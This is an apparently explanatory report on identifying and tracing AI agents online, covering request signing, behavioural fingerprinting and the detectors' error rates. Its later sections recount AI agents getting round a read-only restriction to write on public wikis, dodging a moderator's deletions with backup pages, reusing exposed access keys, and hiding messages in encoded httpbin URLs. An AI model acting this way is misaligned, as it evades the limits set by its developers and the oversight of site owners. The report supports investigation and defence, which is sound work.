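Mistakes in checking signatures can create false links as well as hide true ones. Meunier and Major warn services to look up a key together with the directory it came from. A service that looks up the key alone could accept a signature from one company but record another company's name, because the sender can write any name in the header. Engineers at the ticket company SeatGeek found several smaller problems when they set out to verify requests from ChatGPT's agent, such as adding a second pair of quotation marks to a header that already had them. A failed check may therefore be the service's own fault, so it does not by itself show that the sender is an impostor.

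### Which agents sign in late 2026

When *The 2025 AI Agent Index* appeared in February 2026, ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 surveyed that signed its requests. Several large companies have since joined OpenAI, mostly in part:

| Agent or platform | What it signs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Its outgoing requests |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Bedrock AgentCore (Amazon) | Browser traffic, with one key for the whole service; Amazon plans separate keys for customers |
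| Muse and the Meta-WebIndexer crawler (Meta) | A small share of requests since about 12 October |

Meta did not announce its signatures. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed them in web traffic. Segura advises sites to keep using fingerprints because so few of Meta's requests carry a signature. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* likewise tells site owners to keep checking addresses and User-Agent strings.

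These are consumer products, crawlers and cloud browsers. An agent that runs a script in a sandbox, as the July agents did, uses none of them, and its requests would normally be unsigned.

### Identifying a company, an account or a run

A signature from a company's own web crawler identifies the company that decided what the crawler would do. With an agent, the company signs the requests but a customer usually sets the task, a distinction that Cloudflare's *The age of agents* also draws. A signature from ChatGPT's agent shows that a request came through OpenAI's product, but not which user sent it or whether two requests belong to the same run.

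Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to give each instance, or run, its own identifier and to let the parties dealing with it look up information about it. Their 2025 paper on infrastructure adds that if an agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, an identifier could connect the sub-agents' actions to the agent that started them. Chan and colleagues compare identifiers with the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator stop one program without shutting down the machine.

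The identifier need not be unique across the internet. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique only within one provider's system, from global ones that anyone can refer to. If the four services in the invented case had each received the same global identifier, they could have matched their records directly. With a local identifier, they would also have needed to know which provider issued it, which they could have learned from a verified signature.

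Most of what companies have built since then identifies the customer, not the run. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies, though it has not named the members. Fortune (2026) reported in August on another Cloudflare service, which gives a user a permanent web address as an identity that can be assigned to several agents. The address could help establish that one person was behind those agents, but it would not distinguish between that person's runs.

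*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes something similar, a header with a token that ties the agent to its user's existing credentials. It also proposes that agents declare what they intend to do, but these declarations are of little use to an investigator because an agent that has gone wrong may still declare its original task.

The Web Bot Auth draft lets an agent sign additional headers, so a company could already use one to carry a random number identifying each run. Agreeing on who should be able to read that number is difficult.

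### Escaped agents, stolen keys and tracking

Wang and colleagues object that signing is voluntary, so malicious operators can choose not to sign. They are right, and the designers of Web Bot Auth accept this. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and that sites can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted by TechSpot (2026), says bots now make up around 56% of internet traffic. Most web requests of any kind are unsigned.

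But an agent can cause harm without a hostile operator. If an honest company's software adds the signature outside the model's control, it will still sign everything the agent sends through it after the agent starts misbehaving. Signing should therefore help with agents that misbehave while using their normal connection. It would have helped much less in July, when the agents used a relay instead.

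Services could refuse agents that have no identifier. Chan and colleagues think this is practical for a service that deals only with agents, and harder for one that also serves ordinary software. The code host in the invented case could hardly require everyone who reads a public file to sign their requests.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem for investigators because they can make an innocent company look responsible. Agents that collect credentials might well collect signing keys too. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove it from the directory, but services keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the directory, which can take a day in the draft's example. A service should treat a signature as a reason to ask the company that owns the key whether it sent the request, and the company should check its logs before answering.

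The objection about tracking is the hardest to answer, because an identifier that lets two services recognise an agent during an incident also lets them follow its user the rest of the time. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent an individual person and against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers.

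Some privacy technologies make visits impossible to connect. PACT, a scheme that Cloudflare is developing with browser makers, is meant to indicate whether a site should admit a visitor without revealing who the visitor is or which other sites they have used. It might reduce abuse, but investigators would have nothing to compare across services.

A better compromise for incidents would be for the company hosting the agent to send each site a different identifier for the same run and keep a private record of which ones belong together. The sites could not track users by comparing their lists of identifiers. During an incident, each site could send its identifier to the company, which could confirm that the identifiers came from one run. *Visibility into AI Agents* similarly suggests that only certain parties should see an agent's identifier. However, the sites would depend on the company's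 records and on how quickly it replied, and the scheme would not work for an agent running on its operator's own hardware.

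## Recognising an agent by its behaviour

An agent that runs on its operator's own computer, does not sign its requests and connects from a home IP address leaves few identifiers to compare. But it still has to open pages in some order, fill in forms, write text and respond when a request fails. Services can measure this behaviour and use it to work out what kind of agent visited. Identifying the particular run is much harder and usually requires something more specific, such as a name or phrase that the agent made up during that run.

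### What a service can measure

To see more than the time and order of page requests, a site needs a script in its pages that records each key press, click, scroll and mouse movement, with the time in milliseconds. The script works only if the visitor opens the page in a browser that runs it, so an agent that fetches pages with a short program leaves only entries in the server log. Services also see only the requests that result from an agent's tool calls, not the calls themselves, which are the individual commands the model gives through its harness. One call may produce dozens of requests.

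The table lists the main kinds of behavioural evidence. Some of its examples come from the browser experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The others come from *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), which analyses code contributions, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which uses posts collected from a social network for AI agents.

| Evidence | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
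| Timing | Gaps between requests, posts or key presses | ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts with long pauses between them |
| Order | Sequence of pages, including any the visitor skipped | Four of six agents skipped the last test page in every trial |
| Mouse and keyboard | Events that a script in the page records | Perplexity's Comet browser pasted text instead of typing it |
| Wording | Length, layout and phrasing of posts and messages | Coding agents differed in how they described their changes |
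| Names | Patterns in account, file and project names | Accounts called MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and so on |
| Errors | What the visitor does after a failure, and how soon | Browser Use may refill a form field that it first filled in wrongly |

Many of these habits come from the harness. According to Kang and colleagues, the four agents that skipped the last page start by listing all the pages they intend to visit, and the end of the list is the easiest part to drop. The other two decide one step at a time and reached the last page.

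Typing shows the harness's influence even more clearly. Wang and colleagues found in Skyvern's public code that the agent inserts most of a long text at once, then types only the last 20 characters, with a programmed gap of 10 milliseconds between keys. Their website measured a gap of 9.5 milliseconds. The students in the same experiment typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. For Browser Use, however, the programmed gap is 18 milliseconds and the website measured about 5, probably because the browser processed waiting key presses in batches. Investigators who want a reference fingerprint should therefore measure it by running the agent on a real page rather than rely on the code.

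### Measuring regularity: the Moltbook study

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents only. Posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans attracted worldwide attention, and Li wanted to know whether agents had produced them without human prompting. Agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which woke each agent on a schedule, at intervals of at least four hours, to read the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make those intervals less regular.

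The study measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day. Here are two invented accounts, each with six posts in 20 hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
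|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Irregular | 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 3.0, 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.59 | 1.40 |

For the regular account, the differences from the mean are 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.02, the square root of that is 0.14, and dividing by 4 gives about 0.04. For the irregular account, the squares average 31.2, mostly because of the 15-hour gap. Both accounts post equally often, so a count of posts per day would not distinguish them.

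Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 of these agents, fewer than a fifth, had made the five posts the method required. The widely quoted shares describe only this group, of which 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent may comment as soon as someone mentions it, whatever its schedule.

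Li used a shutdown of Moltbook as a check. A security breach took the site offline on 31 January, and when it returned on 3 February, a person had to log each agent in again. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given are nearly 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall (which does not match the 54.8% above). Li takes this as confirmation that people were directing the irregular accounts.

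The check is weaker than it looks. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so the order of return shows how quickly owners noticed the restart. An attentive owner might still leave all the posting to the agent. The study is also inconsistent about the order, since another passage says the scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.9, which would put a perfectly scheduled agent well inside the human-influenced range unless the analyst removed the outage first.

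A more basic problem is that programs can also post at irregular times. A program that posts at random moments but at a constant average rate has a coefficient of about 1, and one that works in bursts has a higher coefficient. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data, counting comments as well as posts. It classed 99 of them as irregular, yet most acted every few minutes or faster, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person acts. A person can also schedule posts at exact intervals and score close to zero.

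Li had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, so could not calculate an error rate. The content types Li identified by keyword search, such as promotion, were not significantly associated with the timing classes. The coefficient is an easy way to describe a rhythm, but it does not establish who chose that rhythm.

### How well classifiers tell agents apart

Researchers who start the agents themselves avoid this problem, because they know which agent produced each session. They usually report an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of sessions the classifier attributes to an agent that really came from it with the share of that agent's sessions that the classifier finds.

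Wang and colleagues ran seven browser agents 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement together separated all eight groups (the seven agents and the students) almost perfectly. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of telling apart 14 models running in the same harness. They sent the models to Wikipedia and Amazon and tried to identify each one from its clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The best result for one model was 96%, and the averages for the four sets of tasks were between 73% and 79%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

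Both sets of results fell when conditions changed:

| Experiment | F1 in familiar conditions | F1 after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: seven agents and people | Above 0.99 | 0.63–0.80 on a task absent from training |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues: 14 models | 0.73–0.79 | 0.26–0.30 on the other website |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues: six of the models | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 in a second harness, where guessing gives 0.17 |

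The drop on a new website is the most important result for linking activity across services, because a code host and a forum are different websites with different tasks. A forum cannot count on recognising an agent from a fingerprint measured by the code host. Each service would need its own reference sessions, and the two could then compare conclusions, for example that both visitors looked like the same model in the same harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on sessions from both harnesses, their scores rose back to between 0.74 and 0.81, so this kind of preparation helps.

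Wang and colleagues recovered most of their accuracy on new tasks by adding browser details such as screen size and fonts, which raised the score to at least 0.93. This score may overstate how well the method works elsewhere, because the details largely reflected the computers on which the researchers ran the agents, and other users will have different computers.

A classifier also needs enough activity. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. In the invented case, the forum user mlowe_dev would probably have produced too few events for a classifier to identify the model well. The harness may be easier to identify, since Kang and colleagues used connection details as well as behaviour to distinguish agents, people and crawlers with an F1 above 0.6 after only three page requests.

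Agents missing from the training data cause a different kind of error. An ordinary classifier has to choose from its list, so it labels an unfamiliar agent as a familiar one. Researchers can add an "unknown" option and measure how well it works by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar agent gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For most of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues left out of the training data, the AUC was only somewhat above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite was the model they identified best when it was on the list, but when it was left out, its AUC was below 0.5 in three of the four sets of tasks. An investigator with a confident match should therefore ask whether the true agent was on the list at all.

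Written work gives somewhat better results. Ghaleb studied 33,580 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, from five coding agents. Ghaleb's classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 when each pull request counted equally, but 0.84 when each agent did, because it performed worse on the rarer agents. Its AUC for unfamiliar agents was 0.84. Nearly all the useful information came from the descriptions and messages rather than the code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) had already reported 97.2% on the same collection, but only for known agents, and had listed features of the code among the distinctive signs. Ghaleb's result is more relevant to an investigation because it comes from text without the labels that many agents add to their work. Removing those labels lowered the score by only 0.026.

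Researchers can often identify which model wrote ordinary prose, too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier could do this with high accuracy when the models answered the same prompts, and better than chance from only the first few words. Posts from a real incident will be on different subjects, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that existing methods often perform much worse on unfamiliar subjects and later versions of a model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) adds that these methods do not always transfer from one language to another.

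### Why a match rarely identifies one run

*SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that a person's touchscreen gestures carry roughly 20 bits of information, enough in principle to pick one person out of about a million. Agents are harder to tell apart by behaviour because many thousands of customers can use the same model and harness, and every run starts with the same habits.

None of the experiments above tested whether two sessions came from the same run, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents with identical systems as one. Suppose the forum in the invented case was certain that mlowe_dev was a particular commercial agent, and 400 customers had used that agent there the same day. The forum would still have 400 candidates, and would usually need the developer's account records to tell them apart. Finding the same product behind the cloud service's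 suspicious login would make a link more plausible, but only slightly if the product is popular.

Behaviour is more useful for ruling out a link than for confirming one, but different behaviour does not prove that two sessions are unrelated. One run may use a second model for part of its work. Two sessions with the same model and harness can also look different because their users asked for different things. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure, the score of a classifier trained on the original instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44.

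### Traces that can identify a run or a group

Most traces that can single out a run arise during its task. The clearest example in these studies is the link to its own working session that the coding agent Devin often puts in a pull request description. Ghaleb had to delete these links. If the same session link appears in two places, either both records come from the same run or somebody copied the link. File names that a run generates at random are nearly as good, and so is an unusual search query that combines details from one assignment.

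Names that agents choose for themselves need more care. A name based on the task, like PHASEONE10841, is good evidence of which task the agent was given, but weaker evidence of which run it came from. Two copies of one model may also invent the same name independently. Investigators can test for this by giving the model a similar task many times and counting how often the name or phrase recurs. If it never recurs in several hundred attempts, coincidence is a poor explanation. A string that passes this test is also worth searching for elsewhere. Investigators searched for names and phrases to find more of the wikis involved in an incident disclosed in September 2026.

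Shared notes can link the members of a group. The best evidence is a detail that an agent is unlikely to have found elsewhere, especially a mistake. If one agent writes down a wrong file path and an agent at another service tries the same path ten minutes later, the second agent has probably read the first one's notes. A correct path would be weaker evidence, because both agents could have found it independently. Even a copied mistake shows only that the information spread, as did the old keys that agents reused on 19 July.

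Comparing the timing of activity across accounts can also connect them. Li found four Moltbook accounts that posted 131,399 comments between them, nearly all on 5 February. They often commented on the same posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The timing is some evidence for this, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li accepts is evidence against a single operator. Scripts run by different people could also post comments close together if each monitored the same list of new posts. Comparing the 12 seconds with the gaps between other fast commenters would be a fairer test. The pattern disappeared when the four accounts stopped, so a rule based only on 12-second gaps would have missed the high-volume accounts that followed.

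### Disguise, imitation and updates

Operators can disguise an agent's habits, but most of the disguises researchers have tested work badly against a prepared investigator. Random pauses between actions greatly reduced the accuracy of classifiers that Lugoloobi and colleagues had trained on normal sessions, but accuracy largely recovered after they retrained the classifiers on sessions with pauses. During an incident, however, investigators would have to guess the model, the harness and the disguise before they could collect such sessions, and that could take longer than the incident.

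Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six web agents and found that stealth settings often made an agent easier to detect. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Their classifier still recognised every agent session when the researchers replayed real people's mouse movements. It relied on how Playwright produces clicks and scrolls, not on how the model reasoned, so an agent that controls the browser differently might not leave these signs.

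Imitating another agent is easier than passing for a person. Browser Use is openly available, so anyone who wants to leave its fingerprint can run it. A user can also change an agent's habits through instructions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude normally filled in a whole text field at once, but it pressed individual keys when told to type. Models can also resemble each other without deliberate imitation. *Who's Behind the Text?* describes a method that compares a model's writing with that of possible sources. In the test, it correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model, which is a model that has learned from a stronger model's output. Text that resembles one company's model may therefore come from another company's model that was distilled from it.

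Fingerprints go out of date when developers change the model or the harness. During their study, Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT's agent produce several different browser fingerprints, probably because OpenAI had changed something. Kang and colleagues did not test later versions and expect their classifier to need regular retraining. This is less of a problem in a short incident than for a library of fingerprints a company has built up over a year. During the July attack, for instance, investigators would have had time to collect fresh reference sessions. Investigators should record the agent's version and the date with each session, because a hosted agent's old version may no longer be available when a court or another company wants to repeat the comparison.

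### People and ordinary software that look like agents

Many detectors have only two categories, human and bot, and agents fit neither very well. Choudhary and colleagues tested four of these detectors, and three of them each classed between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding a third category for agents removed this error in their test. The main cue was that agents clicked without first moving the mouse.

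People who navigate by keyboard, use voice control or rely on a screen reader may also operate a whole page without moving a mouse, and a password manager can fill in a form field all at once, much as Claude does. AutoGen reads pages through the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. The published error rates cannot establish how often a classifier would mistake a blind visitor for an agent. Choudhary and colleagues used human sessions from people solving visual puzzles with a mouse, and the participants in the study by Wang and colleagues were all undergraduates at one university.

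Ordinary software can also be mistaken for an AI agent. Fayolle and colleagues point out that search engines, uptime monitors and accessibility checkers use bots for legitimate purposes. Companies also use Playwright to test their own websites, with no AI involved. Choudhary and colleagues generated their bot sessions from statistical distributions instead of recording real ones, so their study does not show that the classifier could tell an AI agent from a plain Playwright script.

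Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when agents are rare. If a site has 100,000 visits from people and 100 from agents in a day, a classifier that catches every agent and wrongly flags 1% of the visits from people will flag 1,100 visits, 1,000 of them from people. Keeping the records of those visits for a few extra weeks would do the visitors little harm. Blocking them, or giving their details to another company as suspected agents, could do much more harm, so the site should first look for a session link, a reused credential or some other specific trace.

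## Searching the open web for further traces

Investigators can use a distinctive name or phrase that an agent leaves on one public site to find its traces on others. In late August 2026, outside researchers found thousands of agent posts on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Within a week of their report, other people had used the posts to find traces on at least a dozen more sites.

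None of these researchers had OpenAI's logs, but they still learned a lot because the wiki's edit history is public, and so is its log of visitors' addresses, which most services keep private.

### What happened on the wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three co-authors published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts on several sites. The agents were answering timed research questions, usually five in a row, and used the wiki to pass one another answers and useful links. OpenAI meant them to read the web but not write to it, a restriction they got round because some old wiki software accepts edits through requests that normally only fetch a page. The authors believe that these agents and the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July were separate groups.

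| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful write to DSEWiki, a list of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent sees that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and makes a backup page beginning with ZZZ |
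| 21 June | OpenAI addresses first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | Edits stop abruptly, after activity on 26 of the previous 30 days |
| 26 June | Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visit |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on a different topic |
| 4 September | The Nightingale report appears |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the moderator's date and the size of the June surge. It places the edits of 11 May on the practice page of UseModWiki, whereas the Nightingale report names PublicTestWiki. Agents may have tried both. Either way, 11 May is only the earliest attempt found by the time the Nightingale report was written.

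### Whose agents they were

The investigators could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning or instructions. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), attributing the agents to OpenAI was an educated guess until the company confirmed it. The investigators had several kinds of evidence, but an impostor could easily have faked some of it.

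The agents posted under more than 3,700 names. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, roughly half of the names, such as OAIResearchMar26, referred to OpenAI. Such a name doesn't prove that OpenAI made the agent, because anyone can type it and a model can be wrong about who made it, particularly if it has learned from another company's output. The number of names also doesn't show how many agents there were, because one run can post under several.

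About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This suggests one operator, or very few, since unconnected people would have used many networks. But cloud addresses don't identify the operator, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on Azure, so another company experimenting with those models could have produced both the names and the addresses.

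Requests from OpenAI's own addresses are harder to fake, because a visitor has to receive the site's reply to load a page. OpenAI publishes the address ranges that its crawlers use and those that ChatGPT uses to open pages for customers. But a request from a ChatGPT range may mean only that a customer asked about the wiki.

Visits from address blocks registered to OpenAI are better evidence of the company's involvement. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from OpenAI's San Francisco network appeared on 21 June and resembled a person browsing. An impostor would have needed access to a machine on that network to fake them. But the visits don't show who wrote on the wiki. An employee might have followed a link out of curiosity, or because someone wanted OpenAI to see posts presented as coming from its agents.

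The edits stopped the next day, and the authors infer that OpenAI had found the message board and probably intervened. This is plausible, but the task could also have ended on schedule. About 30% of the visits the authors attribute to individuals at OpenAI took place on 26 June, four days after the edits stopped, so much of the company's interest came too late to explain the stop. Reuters' sources, whom Willison quotes, said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", and Nolan notes that the company's statement gave no date. Somebody at OpenAI evidently looked at the wiki in June, but it is less clear whether they recognised the company's agents.

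A hoax was never likely, because the hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts about obscure statistics on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in ten years. It was more plausible that another operator was using OpenAI's models, and neither the names nor the Azure addresses could rule that out. The visits and the sudden stop were evidence against it, but not conclusive. OpenAI's confirmation resolved the question for DSEWiki because the company could check its own records of the runs.

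The search did not settle whether the July attackers belonged to the same group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains the origin of a "zz" prefix that agents also used in the later incident. But agents can share a habit like this because they run on the same model. The dates also weaken the wiki explanation. The backup page beginning with ZZZ dates from 19 June, but a web archive recorded an agent's request containing the label "zz" two days earlier, on a government site where nobody was deleting pages. The agents may simply have tended to choose those letters.

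### How the researchers searched

After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators wanted to know whether agents had left traces elsewhere, although no site had complained. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, which categories of software an agent could write to with requests meant only for reading. The answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, UseModWiki was second on the list of wikis. The sites that the agents used seem to run on UseModWiki or something derived from it.

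The method relies on one model to predict where another would go. A commenter under *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the forum LessWrong thinks this works because models are trained on much the same text and so produce similar lists of sites. On this view, the agents would have converged on DSEWiki because it came early in their searches. Willison suggests instead that training on this task had built knowledge of the wiki into later versions of the model. OpenAI could say which explanation is right. If Willison's is, Kimi would be a poor guide to the agents' other meeting places, and investigators would do better to query the model the agents ran on.

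Searching became easier once the first posts were public. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who also found the May activity on Hugging Face, had located sites the report did not mention. He gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and phrases the wiki agents reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

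Some of these strings are much better search terms than others. "OpenAIResearcher" could be anyone's username. Two people are unlikely to independently invent DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5, the title of one of the wiki pages, because it combines a data source, an occupation, a degree and a round of the test.

A search for names will miss agents that chose new ones, but the links in their posts may still lead to them. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes how the security company's researchers followed links to about 1,000 further messages:

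1. They noticed that the wiki agents had used httpbin, a free service that programmers use to test web requests.
2. One httpbin function takes encoded text from a web address, decodes it and displays it as a page. The whole message is in the address, so httpbin doesn't need to store anything.
3. A message of this kind leaves no page for an ordinary search engine to find later. But some companies keep indexes of backlinks, which record the addresses that web pages link to.
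4. The researchers searched those indexes for addresses pointing to sites that the agents were known or suspected to have used, such as New York State's education data.
5. They decoded the results, then repeated the search with similar services and with new addresses from the messages they had found.

Zenity Labs argues that the same agents wrote most of these messages, partly because many of them point to the same data sources as the wiki posts and have similar labels, often a word followed by a number. The labels are better evidence than the shared sources, because the researchers had searched for some of those sources, and so were bound to find them, but had not searched for the labels. About a third of the messages concern targets absent from the Nightingale report, including the history of a private school in Srinagar and the result of a South African cycle race. A few dozen are bare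 tests that nobody can attribute. No name appears in both collections, which Zenity Labs expected because the labels belong to messages rather than accounts.

The search also produced a lead that nobody has fully followed up. An address appears in a backlink index because a page links to it, but Zenity Labs has not found the linking pages. The researchers suspect that they are undiscovered message boards.

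### What the volunteers added

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by 9 September researchers had identified at least 12 more websites the agents had reached. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on some simple text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

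Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found that agents had collected exposed access keys and used them to query a public crime-statistics site run by the FBI. Part of the evidence came from Vanderbilt University's public statistics page, which logged tens of thousands of requests from agents to one campus news address. The log, which anyone could read, also showed the FBI queries and one person's access key that the agents had attached to the requests. The key is only weak evidence of a link if it was already public, and agents had found at least one key exposed on GitHub.

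A LessWrong commenter also pointed to traces in Vanderbilt's link shortener. The listed links date from the afternoon of 18 June, during the surge on DSEWiki. At least two led indirectly to files at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose data also appears in Zenity Labs' messages. The timing and destination fit the same group, but they would not be enough on their own to establish a connection, since many programmers use the Commission's files.

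Many of the volunteers worked through Swarmchasers, a group on the chat platform Discord. They told Axios that they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the work had no independent confirmation. Nobody had traced the activity on most of the new sites to a company, and at that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

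Some later finds have better support. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a public URL-scanning service and from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Agents had asked the archive to save pages, and it kept copies with the exact times. On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. The site's data and the codes in many of the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of search problems from Google, about school counsellors and racial bullying.

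The benchmark explains what the agents were doing but not who started them, because any company can use it. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of these fitted the same question. As with the names on the wiki, anyone could have typed that tag. But in one published example, the number after "oai" is 17816834089056622. If its first ten digits count the seconds since the start of 1970, as computer timestamps usually do, they give 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June. The archive captured the request 17 seconds later, at 08:03:45, so a program probably created the tag around the time of the request, rather than a person adding it to the records later.

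Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. These requests also went through Arquivo.pt and sought obscure facts, such as details of divorces between 1905 and 1911. The researchers say the tactics are consistent with OpenAI's agents but do not confidently attribute the requests to the company. That seems right, because other agents could have used a public archive in the same way. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes another reported target, a United Nations site, and three months of activity against it.

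### Why the counts differ

News reports give several totals for the wiki posts, most of which are compatible.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All the sites in the original Nightingale report |
| About 17,000 posts | DSEWiki alone |
| More than 15,000 edits | DSEWiki, as a minimum |
| About 13,000 edits | The week from 16 June |

Ars Technica puts all 18,000 on DSEWiki, which is slightly too many. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* instead gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000. The true total is probably a little higher than the published one, because DSEWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters but may be missing shorter ones, and a few deleted pages on other sites could not be recovered.

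Reports also differ on how long the incident lasted. TechSpot and Ars Technica give six weeks, which roughly matches the period from 24 May to 2 July. Nolan gives two months, which fits better if the count starts on 11 May. SecurityWeek gives three months, perhaps because the dates fall in May, June and July.

Counts of sites are harder to reconcile because researchers counted different things. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) draws on six sets of investigators and counts sites where agents communicated. Nolan's 12 are sites that agents reached, including the FBI's, where they only collected data. The Swarmchasers' 14 include the chemistry wiki, which is also among Nolan's examples, so adding the figures would count at least one site twice. The meaning of "site" is also unclear. Zenity Labs found messages at seven web hosts,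 but three were versions of httpbin and two belonged to another service, so the total is seven if each host counts as a site and four if each service does. An investigator who shares such a list should give the full addresses and say what agents did at each one.

### How publication spoils later evidence

Publishing the data made the wider search possible but made its results harder to trust. A new page signed OAIResearchMar26 would have been an interesting find before 4 September, but after that anyone who had read the report could create one in a minute. A new post in the agents' style may be a joke or an attempt to get a company blamed.

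Copies made in good faith can also produce misleading search results. Willison converted the researchers' data into a searchable database and quoted one agent's warning about deleted pages word for word. A search for that warning can now find his website and any other page that repeats it. An automated search that counts each result as another message board will overcount the boards.

AI agents can read these copies too. An agent that adds ZZZ to a page name in 2027 may belong to a related group or may have read about the wiki. Volunteers' search agents may also visit the suspected sites from cloud addresses, which makes later access logs harder to interpret. Even a visit from OpenAI's network is weak evidence after publication, since OpenAI's staff had good reason to read about the incident.

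Publicity can also lead to the loss of the originals. DSEWiki was unavailable when SecurityWeek wrote about it. Site owners may have good reasons to remove what agents have left. Vanderbilt, for example, could not reasonably leave a stranger's access key public. Investigators should therefore archive a site before telling anyone about it. Nightingale rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and hosts its own copy, with personal details removed.

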